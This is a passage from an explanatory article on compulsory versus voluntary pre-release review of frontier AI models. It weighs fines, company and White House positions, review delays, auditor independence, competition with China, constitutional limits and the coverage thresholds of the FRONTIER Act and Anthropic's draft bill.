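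Even the European fine may not persuade a company to accept a review. The maximum, 3 per cent of a year's turnover, is about 11 days of revenue. In the earlier example, a company would lose five days of revenue by accepting a review. If the maximum fine were the only cost of refusing, refusing would be cheaper unless the chance of that fine exceeded about 46 per cent. The American penalties look smaller still. A fine of $1 million a day would take 1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $36.5 billion a year. The power to remove a model from the market is a stronger threat, and under the FRONTIER Act a wilful breach of an emergency order would also be a crime.

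### Where the companies and the administration stand

Anthropic has asked for the most government power. It supports compulsory testing, independent evaluation and letting the government block dangerous models. In October it circulated a draft bill in Congress that would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and would bar every other agency from suspending one, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Companies could pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The bill would override some state laws, although in June Anthropic wrote that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

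OpenAI wants Congress to set one national standard in place of separate state laws. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, argues that a patchwork of state laws is hard to enforce and uses money that companies could spend on safety research, Gao reports. He would first encourage states to pass similar laws, then have Congress adopt the resulting standard nationally.

Google's Kent Walker proposes an independent body, supported by industry and supervised by the federal government, to verify voluntary audits of frontier models. He would address child safety, copyright and jobs by updating existing laws. Gao places Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia in a separate camp that opposes early restrictions on models themselves. But Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang signed the accord, which Zuckerberg described to reporters as "a start".

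These positions match the companies' interests fairly well. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford evaluators, and a duty that applied to every large developer would also bind their competitors. Companies that release open models have more to lose from any check before release, because they cannot correct a model after people have downloaded it.

The White House called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in the legislative framework it issued in March. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises that plan as creating no new regulatory bodies and overriding state AI laws. After the companies signed the accord, Trump told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models, although his June order depends on federal testers doing so.

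### Would compulsion work better?

The most practical objection to compulsory review is delay. In the debate over the May draft, Neil Chilson counted six models in three months. If one team needed 30 days for each model, reviewing all six would take 180 days, twice the time available. A company could skip the queue under a voluntary scheme but not under a compulsory one. Congress could prevent open-ended delays by letting a company release its model if officials missed their deadline. The FRONTIER Act avoids the queue because it has no approval step, although its verifiers might then discover a problem too late.

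The government also lacks people who can do the work. CAISI's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and Butler doubts that agencies have the expertise and coordination they need. Rep. Lori Trahan's office argues in its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) that private verifiers are more agile than a federal regulator. Such verifiers could probably hire specialists faster, but the NSA would still have to judge the classified cyber threshold.

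Private verifiers risk capture, since a company is unlikely to rehire one that causes it trouble. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator whose bill the White House opposed, said his state was looking for ways to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors. Anthropic's ban on fees tied to the result would not solve this, because a verifier could still lose next year's contract over an unfavorable finding. A regulator that assigned verifiers and paid them from a common fund would remove more of the pressure. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would license the verifiers, and Congress's auditors would report each year on their independence. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute welcomed the bill in a statement carried by Capitol Releases but wanted clearer auditing provisions.

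Opponents also fear that compulsory review would help China, though this is a stronger argument against slow review than against compulsory review. UK AISI estimated a lead of four to seven months over open-weight models. A 30-day delay would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead, while a five-day delay would use up 2 to 4 per cent. The delay would not grow with each model, because companies could keep training new models at the same pace even if every American release came 30 days later. They would mainly lose revenue and what they learn from users.

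Congress can regulate products sold across the country, so a statute could supply the authority that the June order lacks. The Constitution would still limit what the statute could require. Courts treated computer source code as speech in disputes over encryption around 2000, and a company could argue that having to get permission to publish a model's weights is censorship in advance. Nobody knows whether a court would also treat weights as speech, since they are billions of numbers that no person can read. A law that required companies to submit models for testing, but didn't let the government block publication, would be easier to defend. The Supreme Court has also held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets that a company submitted under a promise of confidentiality, so a compulsory scheme would need strong protection against leaks.

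The best argument for mandatory review is that voluntary duties apply only to the companies that accept them, while a competitor that declines can launch first. The accord has the same weakness, with only six signatories. A law would bind every company above its threshold, including those the White House did not invite to its meetings.

The FRONTIER Act requires an audit only from developers with both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion but sold nothing would have to report on its models but would not need an audit. Anthropic's framework would cover developers of very large models that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It would therefore cover the same laboratory,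 even without revenue, if its spending continued at that rate.
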